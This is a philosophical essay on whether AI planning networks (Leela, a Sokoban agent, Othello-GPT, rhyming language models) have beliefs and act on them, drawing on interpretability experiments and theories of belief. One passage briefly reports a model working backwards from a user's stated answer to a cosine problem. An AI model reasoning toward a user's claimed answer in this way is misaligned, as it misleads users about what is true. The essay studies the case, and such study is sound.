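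Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, explains how this could happen. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and move on to a more valuable one only if it finds no acceptable move. If its standards favour aggressive moves, which are rare early in the game, it will often get as far as the queen. The cause could also lie partly in how opponents play, if they frustrate the program's tactics until only the queen can protect its knights. The Sokoban agent's tendency to choose short routes is like the first case because it is a by-product of how paths grow.

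The rule about pushing is more than a side effect, because particular weights extend a planned path by one square. But Cummins distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. A novice whose appliance won't start may remember that unplugged appliances don't work and infer that she should check the plug. An expert just checks the plug, and a program could do the same by executing an instruction to check, without representing the reason for it. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled but has no belief about stretching. He holds that a belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment against evidence.

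By these standards, the rule about pushing is not a belief. The network can apply the rule but can't examine it. If boxes suddenly began to slide two squares, the weights would stay the same, whereas a person would probably change her mind after a push or two. (The agent's memory might allow some adjustment, but nobody has reported any.)

The rule could still be a general belief on Armstrong's theory, because these weights extend the agent's map of where a box will go. They also do more than make the agent act, because the network uses them both to build a path and to erase one that is blocked. Still, "know-how" seems the better description as long as there is no evidence that the agent can revise the rule. Cummins allows that people attribute know-how to systems that only execute their rules, though he denies that such systems know the rules. The paths the weights produce are stronger candidates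 for belief, since they change with the board and other parts of the network use them.

### From a plan to a belief

If planning requires beliefs about consequences, then any evidence of a plan is also evidence of belief, though the plan itself need not be a belief. This argument works fairly well for planning in the strict sense, because researchers can show such planning only by finding predicted consequences that affect the agent's choice. For example, the Sokoban agent's rejection of a path that runs into a wall is evidence of something like a belief about where the push would lead.

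The argument fails if a "plan" is just a series of represented steps that the agent then carries out. Cummins describes directions to his house that consist only of left and right turns and numbers of intersections and houses. A driver can follow them without knowing where the house is or where any other turn would take her. A chess player can memorise an opening in the same way. She knows her third move in advance, and she may play her first move because it belongs to the same sequence, but she may not know why any of the moves are good. A network could also store a routine in which a rook move to h4 follows a sacrifice on g6.

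Researchers can test for such a routine by changing a detail that alters the consequences but leaves the familiar pattern in place. The altered chess boards partly do this. Leela gives the knight sacrifice a much lower probability when a pawn on h6 blocks the rook, so it is not following a routine that ignores h6. It could still be following a more elaborate routine that checks whether h6 is empty. Jenner and colleagues also chose altered boards to which Leela responded strongly, so these boards can't show how often such details affect its move probabilities. A better test would spoil the same line in many different ways, including some unlikely to have appeared in training, and would count every board whether or not Leela responded.

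The argument is weakest for rhymes. A model that represents "rabbit" and writes "like a" may only have learned that "like a" often comes before the name of an animal. It need not represent what would happen if it wrote something else.

### How to tell a forecast from an instruction

In ordinary play, the Sokoban agent's pushes have the effects it was trained to expect, and a language model usually writes its whole line itself. A forecast of what will happen and an instruction to make it happen therefore have the same content. To separate them, researchers could keep the goal fixed and change how the opponent or the environment behaves. The table gives three possible experiments.

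| Network | Change | If the state is a forecast | If it is an instruction or part of a routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | The opponent usually declines sacrifices | Leela represents a refusal | Leela still represents a capture |
| Sokoban agent | A box pushed right from a marked square moves down | The marked square has "down" | The marked square has "right" |
| Language model | A partner adds the last word of each line and always picks an animal | The model represents an animal | The model still represents a rhyme |

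The chess experiment needs positions where the opponent has a real choice, which the g6 puzzle does not provide. Researchers would also have to add information about the opponent to Leela's input and train the network further. They could then change the represented reply from a capture to a refusal, without changing the board, and see whether Leela picks the first move that works best against a refusal. If it did, the represented reply would have an effect that fits its content.

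The Sokoban agent would also need more training, to learn that pushing a box right from a marked square sends it down. A single path channel could then no longer represent both the direction of the push and the direction the box moves. The network might develop separate channels for them, which would suggest that the original channels could represent both only because the two directions were the same. But the extra training might create this separation, so the result would not necessarily apply to the original agent.

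The language model experiment could avoid this problem, because a prompt can describe the partner or show examples of the partner's choices. The model's goal would be to write a line that makes sense once the partner finishes it. If the model represented an animal at the line break and chose words that led up to one, that representation would be guiding its writing as a forecast of the partner's word. It could not be an instruction to write the animal's name, because the partner would write that word.

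## Do these states serve different goals and tasks, as beliefs do?

A chess player who expects her opponent to take a knight can use that expectation to win, to lose on purpose to a child, or to explain the position to a friend. An instruction to move the rook to h4 is less flexible, because it is useful only if that is the move to play. The five conditions for belief therefore require that a state can combine with separate goals and is available across tasks. Researchers have tested the planning networks least on these two conditions.

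### States that are too isolated to be beliefs

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) discusses mental states that help produce beliefs but don't seem to be beliefs themselves. One example comes from Julesz's experiments on depth perception, in which people looked at two patterns of random dots, one with each eye. The patterns were identical except for a patch of dots that was shifted slightly sideways in one of them. People saw this patch in front of or behind the rest, but couldn't say why. Some state in them carried information about the shift, but it led only to judgements about depth and perhaps a few other visual features. Someone who *believed* that the dots had been shifted could also conclude that the experimenter had edited the picture.

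Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain grammatical rule, then Chomsky is mistaken. She will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken if she comes to believe that English has the rule, but she won't if her brain only stores the rule and uses it to understand sentences.

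Gilbert Harman held that even the stimulation of the retina counts as a belief, because the perceiver uses it as a premise in working out what is there. Stich replied that inference can involve states other than beliefs. If he is right, a network's state could take part in something like inference, for example from a third move to a first, and still be as isolated as the signal for depth. (Stich also thought that people normally have conscious access to their beliefs, which is much harder to test in a network.)

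*The generality of particular thought* explains Gareth Evans's 1982 *generality constraint*, which requires that someone who can think that a is F can also think that a is G and that b is F, for a reasonable range of cases. Under this constraint, a player who can think that the rook is under attack must also be able to think that the rook is safe and that the knight is under attack. The paper rejects a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one.

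Stich and Evans were concerned with how thoughts relate to each other, whereas the requirement that goals be separate from beliefs concerns how a belief combines with desires. The poisoner and the cook, for example, act differently on the same belief because they want different things. If a state always favours the same action whatever the agent wants, the goal is built into the state.

### How narrow can a belief be?

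These requirements might exclude most animals. Carruthers (2007), in *Invertebrate Minds*, argues that many invertebrates, including navigating insects and spiders, have beliefs, desires and plans that resemble ours in basic respects. In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (2012), he distinguishes several versions of Evans's constraint and argues that the well-motivated ones support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. Aguilera Dreyse argues instead that honeybees don't satisfy the constraint. *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals* proposes intermediate grades of ability for animals that may recombine concepts in more than the simplest way but less freely than people.

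However, a belief can be narrow in its subject and still serve different goals. Suppose a squirrel can use its knowledge of where a dog sleeps only to choose a route. It might still avoid the dog on most days and go towards it when there is food beside the dog's basket. By this standard, a network that represents only chess positions could have beliefs about chess. If a state has only one fixed effect within chess, that counts against its being a belief.

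### A board representation with one use

Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of Othello moves, shows how much a state can do without separate goals. In Othello, players take turns placing discs, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 20 million random games, and its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases. A second version, trained without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised the games.

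Li and colleagues edited the network's activations until a probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Edits also worked for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have learned what to do on them from its training games.

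Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same board. The network represents discs mainly as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With this coding, a linear probe read the squares with up to 99.6% accuracy, and adding one direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc. Late in games, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. It therefore probably has ways to find legal moves without the whole board, though editing the represented board still changed its predictions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found evidence of the board layout in seven language models that they trained on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

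Othello-GPT's board representation is accurate, the network uses it, and editing it changes the predicted moves to fit the edited board. But the training games were random, so nothing in training made one legal move better than another. The network's goal could be described as predicting legal moves, but this goal never changes, so we can't tell whether the board representation is a belief that serves the goal or a stage in a fixed procedure for finding legal moves. The depth signal has the same limitation, because it leads to only one kind of judgement.

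Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, whose players were trying to win. They measured how much each square's represented state contributed to the network's top prediction. In the version trained on random games, almost all the squares that contributed were those that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares contributed too. A network can therefore use a board representation for more than determining which moves are legal. But this comparison involves two networks with separately learned weights, whereas a person can use one belief about the board both to list the legal moves and to choose the best.

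### The same board, played well or badly

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, came closer to changing the goal of a single network. He trained small language models on 16 million human chess games written as text. The larger one has 50 million weights and makes legal moves 99.8% of the time. To test its representation of the board, he found a piece the model was about to move and deleted it from the model's activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. After this edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on the board without that piece. Only 40.5% of the unedited model's moves would have been legal on that board, and the illegal ones were usually attempts to move the missing piece.

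The model had also learned to estimate how strong the players were, which helps it predict their moves. Karvonen took the model's average activations over 2,000 games by stronger players and subtracted its average over 2,000 games by weaker ones. When he subtracted this difference from the model's activations, its score against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it made little difference in normal games, but raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that started with 20 random moves.

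Karvonen found that over 98% of the model's moves remained legal, so its representation of the board apparently remained intact. The same board can therefore lead to better or worse moves, depending on another state in the network. He suggests that the model estimates the players' skill in parallel with working out the board and the possible moves, and that this estimate then influences which move it selects.

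But skill is not a goal, because a weak player still wants to win. The skill estimate is more like a belief about who is playing. A player trying to lose would look for ways to give her queen away, whereas a weak player sometimes fails to protect it. Researchers could check whether the weakened model consistently picks the worst moves available or only makes more mistakes. Consistently picking the worst moves would suggest that the model uses its knowledge of the board to lose rather than to win.

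### Do the planning states serve more than one goal?

The Sokoban agent can cope with extra boxes and new walls, which is evidence that its plans generalise to new boards, but its task is always the same. Working in new settings doesn't show that a state serves different goals, since a blink reflex also works in rooms the person has never entered.

The plan has several uses within the puzzle, which is better evidence. The agent's planned walk influences the planned route of a box, and the network probably also uses the plan to predict future reward. The plan is therefore less isolated than the depth signal, though these uses all serve the same goal.

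The targets also move from level to level, so the same arrangement of boxes and walls can require different pushes. The agent's weights contain information about what a push does, and this information applies to any arrangement of targets. In a thin sense, then, the agent combines this information with a goal that varies, a little like a thermostat whose dial is turned.

However, the network always treats a target as somewhere to put a box. For an agent that wanted to make the level unsolvable, the information that a push leads into a dead end would be a reason to make that push. In the trained network, walls put negative values into the path channels, and these values both register the obstacle and erase the path. An agent with the opposite goal would need to keep the information about the obstacle but reverse its effect on the plan, and there is no evidence that this network could separate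 the two.

Leela was also trained for a single goal, and the network has no input for setting a different one. Researchers could train a new policy head to pick losing moves from Leela's existing activations, but like a probe, this would show only that the information is available. A better experiment would add an input for "win" or "lose", train the whole network further, and test whether the representation of the third move has opposite effects under the two settings.

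Language models also use the word features involved in planning, such as those for "green" and "accountant", for other tasks. But a word such as "rabbit" is neither true nor false by itself, so the candidate for a belief is the whole claim that this line will end in "rabbit".

Reuse of the feature fits Evans's constraint, which is about combining concepts in new ways. The injection experiments also support this, since a "green" feature from one poem could replace a planned word in another. Stich requires that the whole claim be available for other inferences, which feature reuse doesn't show. One could test this by asking the model, after the first line, which rhyming word it expects to use. If replacing "rabbit" at the line break changed both the answer and the line, the state would be serving two tasks.

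None of the studies of Leela, the Sokoban agent or rhyming models discussed above changed the network's goal while holding its representation of a future step fixed. On present evidence, these states are furthest from meeting the condition that they combine with separate goals.

### What competence at many goals implies

Another approach is to start with an agent that succeeds at many goals and ask what information it must contain. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can recover an approximate transition model from such an agent's choices.

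Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which it is possible to get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads to a given state never changes. The agent sees the whole state and always has at least two actions. Given a goal and the history so far, it always picks the same action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or an either-or choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. (The proof actually needs this only for a small set of suitable goals.)

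The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. An observer tells the agent to push it ten times and lets it choose in advance whether success means the door opening more than k times or at most k times. If k is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. If k is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A competent agent will therefore change its choice when k goes from 6 to 7, and from this the observer can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

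If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with probability 0.5, a perfect agent with goals of up to 51 steps gives an estimate of that probability within 0.1 of the truth. If the agent achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate, the error can be up to 0.2. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, and the average error fell as the agents became competent at longer goals.

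A second theorem shows that the result depends on goals that take more than one step. If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Later work relaxes some of the other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also cover such agents, provided that the environment restarts from time to time.

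Richens and colleagues say that the theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan, or what the agent knows. The model is in the agent's *policy*, the complete rule for what it would do given each goal and history. A table that listed a good action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without ever computing a prediction. The observer's method calculates the predictions, much as a complex probe can compute an answer that the network never computed. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that recovers the agent's own view of its environment, but this variant assumes that the agent has such a view.

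The theorem doesn't apply directly to the networks discussed here. The Sokoban agent and Leela each have only one overall goal, and some states in their games can't be reached from others, because a box in a corner can't come out again and a captured piece doesn't return to the board. But the theorem suggests a better subject for research, an agent that pursues many different goals in the same small world. Its behaviour would guarantee that it contained information about consequences, and researchers could then look for the activations that carry that information. This would also partly answer an objection from Friedman and Duede (2026). *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* argues that matching internal representations to beliefs and desires is too fragile without evidence from behaviour.

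### Beliefs about facts in language models

Two studies from 2026 report that language models have states that work like beliefs. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tests a proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires a system to form beliefs, act on them and monitor them. The paper defines a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to an input, and an action as the model's final answer. If a prompt asks for the capital of France but also states that the capital is New York, representations of "Paris" and "New York" count as competing beliefs.

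To measure these, they took activations from the model as it reasoned in writing and inserted each one into a separate run, where the model had to describe it. An answer's *belief dominance* is the share of these descriptions that mention it. The true answer's dominance minus the false answer's is positive when the true answer is stronger. The table shows the median of this difference on factual questions.

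| Added to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| A statement that the false answer is correct | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same, credited to a Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The same, with an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
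| The same, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The models usually gave the dominant answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then took an activation that encoded the answer a model had not chosen and added it repeatedly while the model reasoned. This shifted the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, task and answer, compared with 50% expected by chance. These figures count any shift, however small, so they don't show how often the final answer changed.

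The model may represent New York strongly because it is about to give that answer, whether or not it represents the answer as true. The representation alone is therefore not a belief that New York is the capital of France. Similarly, a person who has to treat a customer as always right can say "New York" without changing her mind about France. The instruction to trust the user resembles a change of goal, but it also changed the measured belief, so the experiment doesn't show one belief serving two goals.

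The same study contains better evidence that these states are available across tasks. The models saw 30 example questions, each labeled from 1 to 3 for how dominant an answer had been, and then had to label further questions without being told what the labels meant. On factual questions, Gemma's accuracy was 42% to 48% and Llama's was 46% to 54%, compared with 33% by chance. When the researchers injected a representation of the false answer, Gemma gave that answer's dominance the highest label in 47% of cases, up from 17%. So the kind of state that influences the model's answers can also influence its reports. On a second task, about what pronouns refer to, Llama did little better than chance.

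In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used probes on whole activations and single attention heads to test Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering them along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

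Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked about facts and pronouns, and Mendozza and Søgaard looked for representations of truth, so neither study is about planning. A model could have beliefs about the capital of France without representing what would follow if it wrote a particular word.

The carrot couplet would allow a more direct test. Researchers could ask the model to end the second line with the most obvious rhyme, or to avoid that rhyme. They would first have to check that "rabbit" was equally active at the line break under both instructions, since instructions can change the state as well as the goal. They could then strengthen the "rabbit" state. If it carries the information that "rabbit" is the obvious rhyme, this should make that ending more likely under the first instruction and less likely under the second. If "rabbit" becomes more likely under both, the state is closer to a command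 to write the word.

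## How far does the answer depend on one's theory of belief and action?

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, so they would still disagree about whether these networks have beliefs even if researchers gave the networks new goals and tasks and published every result. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, distinguishes deep theories of belief from shallow ones. Deep theories treat a belief as an internal state that represents the world and takes part in reasoning, while shallow theories treat it as a disposition of the whole system, more like being conscientious. Experiments on activations may examine the belief itself if a deep theory is right, but if a shallow theory is right, they examine only what produces the behaviour that matters.

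### Beliefs as inner representations

*Representationalists* such as Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold a deep theory. They say that believing something means standing in the right relation to a structured mental representation, and that the relation counts as belief because of how the mind acquires, stores and changes such representations. They think behaviour can reveal what is stored. Someone who knows that there are eight planets will also agree that there are fewer than 127, but she has probably never stored that second fact. She should take slightly longer to agree to it, because she has to infer it. The Sokoban agent's need for extra time in long corridors is a similar but weaker clue, because any network that passes information from square to square takes longer over longer distances.

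Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take five conditions from rival theories of representation and argue that language models have states that meet them all. The conditions are that a state carries information about the world, helps to cause behaviour, takes part in familiar kinds of reasoning, mirrors the structure of what it represents, and owes its role to a process of selection, such as evolution or training. Among the planning states, the Sokoban agent's path best meets the structural condition, because neighbouring squares on the board are also neighbours in the agent's memory, so a planned route has the same shape in both. A planned word such as "rabbit" has much less structure to mirror.

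Representationalists think that a representation is a belief only if it is used in a particular way. Someone who believes it will rain and someone who hopes it will rain can have the same representation and use it differently. A network with beliefs should therefore treat an outcome it expects differently from one it is trying to bring about. The Sokoban agent's path channels represent both the routes it expects and the routes it is trying to take, and nobody has found a separate representation of routes that it expects but does not pursue.

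Some representationalists ask for much more. According to Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat several features as essential to belief: people acquire beliefs automatically, feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts them, and hold them more strongly after repeating them. There is no evidence of such discomfort in any of these networks, and the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied keeps nothing from one position to the next that repetition could strengthen.

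Shevlin suggests that the right standard depends on what we want to explain. Vertebrates detect light with one type of cell, while insects and molluscs use another, so a theory of vertebrate vision should include the vertebrate cell, but a theory of vision in general should not require it. Similarly, discomfort may belong in a theory of human belief without being necessary for belief in general.

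### Beliefs as patterns of behaviour

Daniel Dennett held that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this method the *intentional stance*. As Frankish explains, it is an alternative to predicting from the laws of physics or from what a thing was designed to do. One of Dennett's examples is a chess computer, since the practical way to predict its next move is to ask what it wants and what it thinks will happen.

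On this view, Leela had beliefs before anyone looked at its activations. In some puzzles, Leela finds a winning sacrifice and then plays safe, although a rational player would choose the sacrifice. These puzzles need not count against the view, because we could predict the moves better by treating Leela as a strong player who distrusts sacrifices. A careful opponent could discover this just by watching it play.

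Dennett also warned against attributing more detailed beliefs than the behaviour supports. A thermostat can't distinguish a room from anything else it might heat, so it has no beliefs about rooms. By the same rule, the Sokoban agent has no beliefs about boxes in particular, because it would respond identically to anything that looked and moved like a box.

For Dennett, findings about mechanism are still indirect evidence of what a system would do in new situations. For example, the Sokoban agent's planned paths fade after 10 to 15 squares, which correctly suggests that the agent will fail on much larger boards.

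Dennett's standard may be too generous. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that the "beliefs" of a chess computer are so confined to the game that they probably share little of scientific interest with human beliefs. Language models have belief-like states about almost anything people write about, and can combine these states. By this measure, a language model is a better candidate for belief than the Sokoban agent, although the Sokoban agent shows stronger evidence of planning.

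Eric Schwitzgebel defends another shallow theory in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. On this theory, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed, among other things, to say so, to avoid wearing them, to feel revolted on seeing them, and to think less of a friend's taste if she buys a pair. The belief is nothing more than this pattern, just as being an extravert is nothing more than acting, thinking and feeling like one. It doesn't matter whether the believer has a brain, or how that brain works, as long as something reliably supports the pattern.

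A chess player who believes that her rook can give mate on h4 will play for the mate. She will also mention it if someone asks, feel surprised if the rook turns out to be blocked, and conclude that her opponent should have guarded the square. Leela shows the first of these dispositions but cannot show most of the others. Schwitzgebel would probably call Leela an in-between case of belief at most, especially since he thinks that conscious experience is part of ordinary belief.

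Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*" for systems that may not be conscious. A language model has a belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer, relies on it when answering related questions, rarely contradicts it, and keeps to it unless given new evidence. He thought the models of early 2025 came close to this for very well-known facts but not for obscure ones. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements and concluded it was cobalt.

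By these standards, a state that makes a model write "like a" before "rabbit" is a belief* that the line will end in "rabbit" only if the model also gives that answer when asked and draws suitable conclusions from it.

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that representationalism assumes too much about how minds are built. One problem is specifying which representations cause behavior, which can be hard even when researchers can inspect the whole network. Gemma 3 27B became much worse at planning rhymes only when researchers blocked its access to both the line break and the last word of the first line. If the model has a belief about the coming rhyme, it is unclear which position holds it.

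A representationalist could reply that a mind may store the same belief twice. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people keep beliefs in separate fragments, which different processes can access at different times. This would explain how Leela could represent a winning line that the process favouring safe moves does not use. But a theory that allows enough fragments risks making almost any behaviour compatible with almost any belief.

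### Block's lookup machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) gives the best-known argument that behaviour can't settle such questions. Block imagines a judge who converses with a machine by typing for an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time, so a large enough team could in principle list every one in which the machine's side is sensible. The machine stores this list. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next sentence.

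This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence it shows belongs to the people who wrote the list. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*. Psychologism rules out some kinds of process but doesn't require every intelligent being to work as we do, so Block would accept Martians whose minds process information very differently.

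A machine like this is practical for a single Sokoban level. Four boxes can occupy 64 squares in 635,376 ways, and the player can stand on any of the other 60 squares, so there are at most about 38 million positions. A table could list the best step for each, and an agent that looked up its steps there would play perfectly without computing what any push would do. If we think this agent has no beliefs about pushing boxes, but that an agent that worked out the same steps might, then we are treating mechanism as relevant to belief.

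Philosophers who emphasise behaviour have several replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a journal article on Block's argument, contends that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One possible difference in behaviour is that the machine can't discuss anything that happened after its programmers finished the list. Block anticipated this objection, replying that a person can be intelligent without following the news, so the programmers could imitate someone like Robinson Crusoe.

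Another reply is to accept the conclusion that Block finds absurd. If a system had all the dispositions of a believer, including the right experiences, Schwitzgebel would call it a believer however it worked. Block's machine might lack those experiences, so Schwitzgebel needn't say that it has full beliefs.

A more practical reply is that nobody could build such a machine for any complex task. Even in Sokoban, if each of the 64 squares can be either wall or floor, there are about 18 billion billion possible layouts, without counting where the boxes go. A system that copes with unfamiliar levels must therefore work out at least part of its answer, so good behaviour is evidence of the right kind of process.

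This is a good reason not to worry about literal tables, but many possibilities lie between a table and a planner. One is a large collection of heuristics, which Guez and colleagues' behavioural tests couldn't rule out in the Sokoban agent.

### Does lookahead answer Block's objection?

Leela is not a lookup machine, because it has far too few weights to store a move for every chess position and its choice can depend on information about a later move. The Sokoban agent is not one either, because it builds each route from rules that apply everywhere on the board.

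Block's objection also applies to systems that merely repeat someone else's intelligence. He describes Jones, who seems brilliant when he plays two grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves into the other game. Leela, which learned by imitating a program that searches, is more like a pupil who has learned from a master's games than like Jones. It can play in positions that its teacher never saw, while Jones needs a grandmaster to answer every position. The comparison with Jones doesn't apply to the Sokoban agent, because it had no teacher to copy.

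A language model is harder to assess because it was trained on so much verse. If it completed a couplet from memory, the couplet would show the poet's intelligence rather than the model's. The carrot couplet alone can't rule out recall, but the injection experiments make recall unlikely as a general explanation, because the model could hardly have memorized lines whose endings the researchers chose.

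Escaping the objection does not make a network intelligent or show that it has beliefs. Block says that his machine lacks "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning or problem-solving, but admits that he can't say exactly what this richness is. The Sokoban agent's rules for extending a path are modestly general, since they work on any level, but they cover only pushing boxes.

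### Are the inner findings too fragile?

Friedman and Duede argue in a May 2026 draft that researchers should start from behaviour, an approach they take from a debate in neuroscience. In that debate, John Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone studying only an ostrich feather would discover that feathers are useful for flight. They also described research on fish that locate objects with electric fields. Researchers applied signals to the whole body of the fish and learned how the fish avoid jamming one another. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

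One concern is that a probe can't distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose. A lawyer can treat her client as innocent in court without believing that he is. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, while what a person accepts can change with what is at stake. To find out which state someone is in, we have to see what they do when the evidence or the stakes change.

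In the cosine problem, for example, a state representing the user's answer of 4 guided Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning as it worked backwards from that answer. The model may have treated the answer as true only for the purpose of that reply. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the user is often wrong, or that a mistake would have serious consequences, and checking whether it still works backwards.

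Friedman and Duede raise a similar concern about intentions. They discuss the philosopher Williams's doubt that a model is committed to a planned rhyme, given that other possible rhymes continue to influence the line. They reply that people also keep a plan B in mind, and carry out plan A in ways that leave plan B open. When researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the carrot couplet, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", as it would if "habit" were its plan B. It would do the same if it had not yet decided on a rhyme, so the experiment alone does not show which description is right.

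The history of the chess research partly supports Friedman and Duede. Researchers had to look beyond the puzzles that Leela solves to find that it can represent a winning line and play a different move. But behaviour alone would also have misled them, because anyone who saw Leela miss a winning sacrifice would naturally think it had not found the move, even though its activations contained information about the winning line.

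The rhyming experiments also provide evidence for both sides. A researcher who relied on probes would have credited many open models with a plan at the line break, but patching suggests the models hardly use it. But reading the couplets would not reveal whether a model prepared its rhyme early or retrieved it at the last moment, because both methods can produce much the same couplet.

The argument is therefore much stronger against probes than against interventions, which already measure behaviour. Friedman and Duede accept that research on mechanisms can contribute, but they don't think it can provide most of the evidence. They ask for *severe* tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the capacity. The sealed-corridor experiment comes close to this standard. If the arrows were merely a by-product of the Sokoban agent's decisions, editing its planned walk probably wouldn't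 change its plan for the box.

### Are the outputs actions?

A network can show belief-guided action only if its outputs count as actions. The three kinds of network differ in how they were trained and in whether their outputs affect their later inputs.

| Network | Main training | Did its outputs change its later inputs in training? | Do they in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Imitating a search program | No | Yes, but it keeps no memory of its earlier computation |
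| Sokoban agent | Reward | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | Predicting existing text, then post-training | Not while predicting text; yes when training rewards its own answers | Yes, because it reads each word it has written |

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model, considered apart from the chatbot or robot it may be part of, does not have beliefs in the full sense. It can continue "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", but it can't check this against anything outside the text. He thinks a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world. It becomes more reasonable to speak of belief when a model belongs to a larger system that can consult sources, process images or control a robot.

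The Sokoban agent meets this standard fairly well within its very small world. It observes the result of every step and can revise its plan, though perhaps not its rule about what pushing a box does. Leela has no earlier expectation to correct. A language model writing a couplet can check only the text itself.

Goldstein and Levinstein think a system can have beliefs and desires even if it acts only by producing text, because we would not deny them to a person who could act only by writing. They also point out that some language models control robots, and that others write and test software over many steps, changing their plans when something fails.

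Frankish agrees that language models have beliefs, at least on a shallow theory. He asked ChatGPT questions about Balzac's wedding, including where a fan who wanted to visit the site should go. He thinks the only way to predict the answers was to assume that the model believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv. But an intentional action also requires a desire, and Frankish sees no reason to think that the model wants to inform or help anyone, since it has no needs that communication would satisfy. The only desire he attributes to it is to play what he calls the *chat game*, which requires replies that are cooperative by human standards. He concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one basic desire.

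For Frankish, an instruction to reply in verse changes the rules of the game for that conversation. Writing towards "rabbit" would then be an action, but only as a way of making a good move. This matters for the condition that a belief should combine with separate goals, because even if a language model has only one basic desire, researchers can vary the smaller goals that serve it by changing the instructions.

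Patrick Butlin's account of agency gives more weight to how a system learned. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment can act for reasons. The Sokoban agent clearly belongs in the first group, and it may belong in the second because it learned part of a transition model and uses it to reject routes.

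Leela is a weaker case on this account, because training never exposed it to the results of its own moves. For language models, it would help to know whether reinforcement learning on their own answers creates the ability to plan rhymes or only strengthens it.

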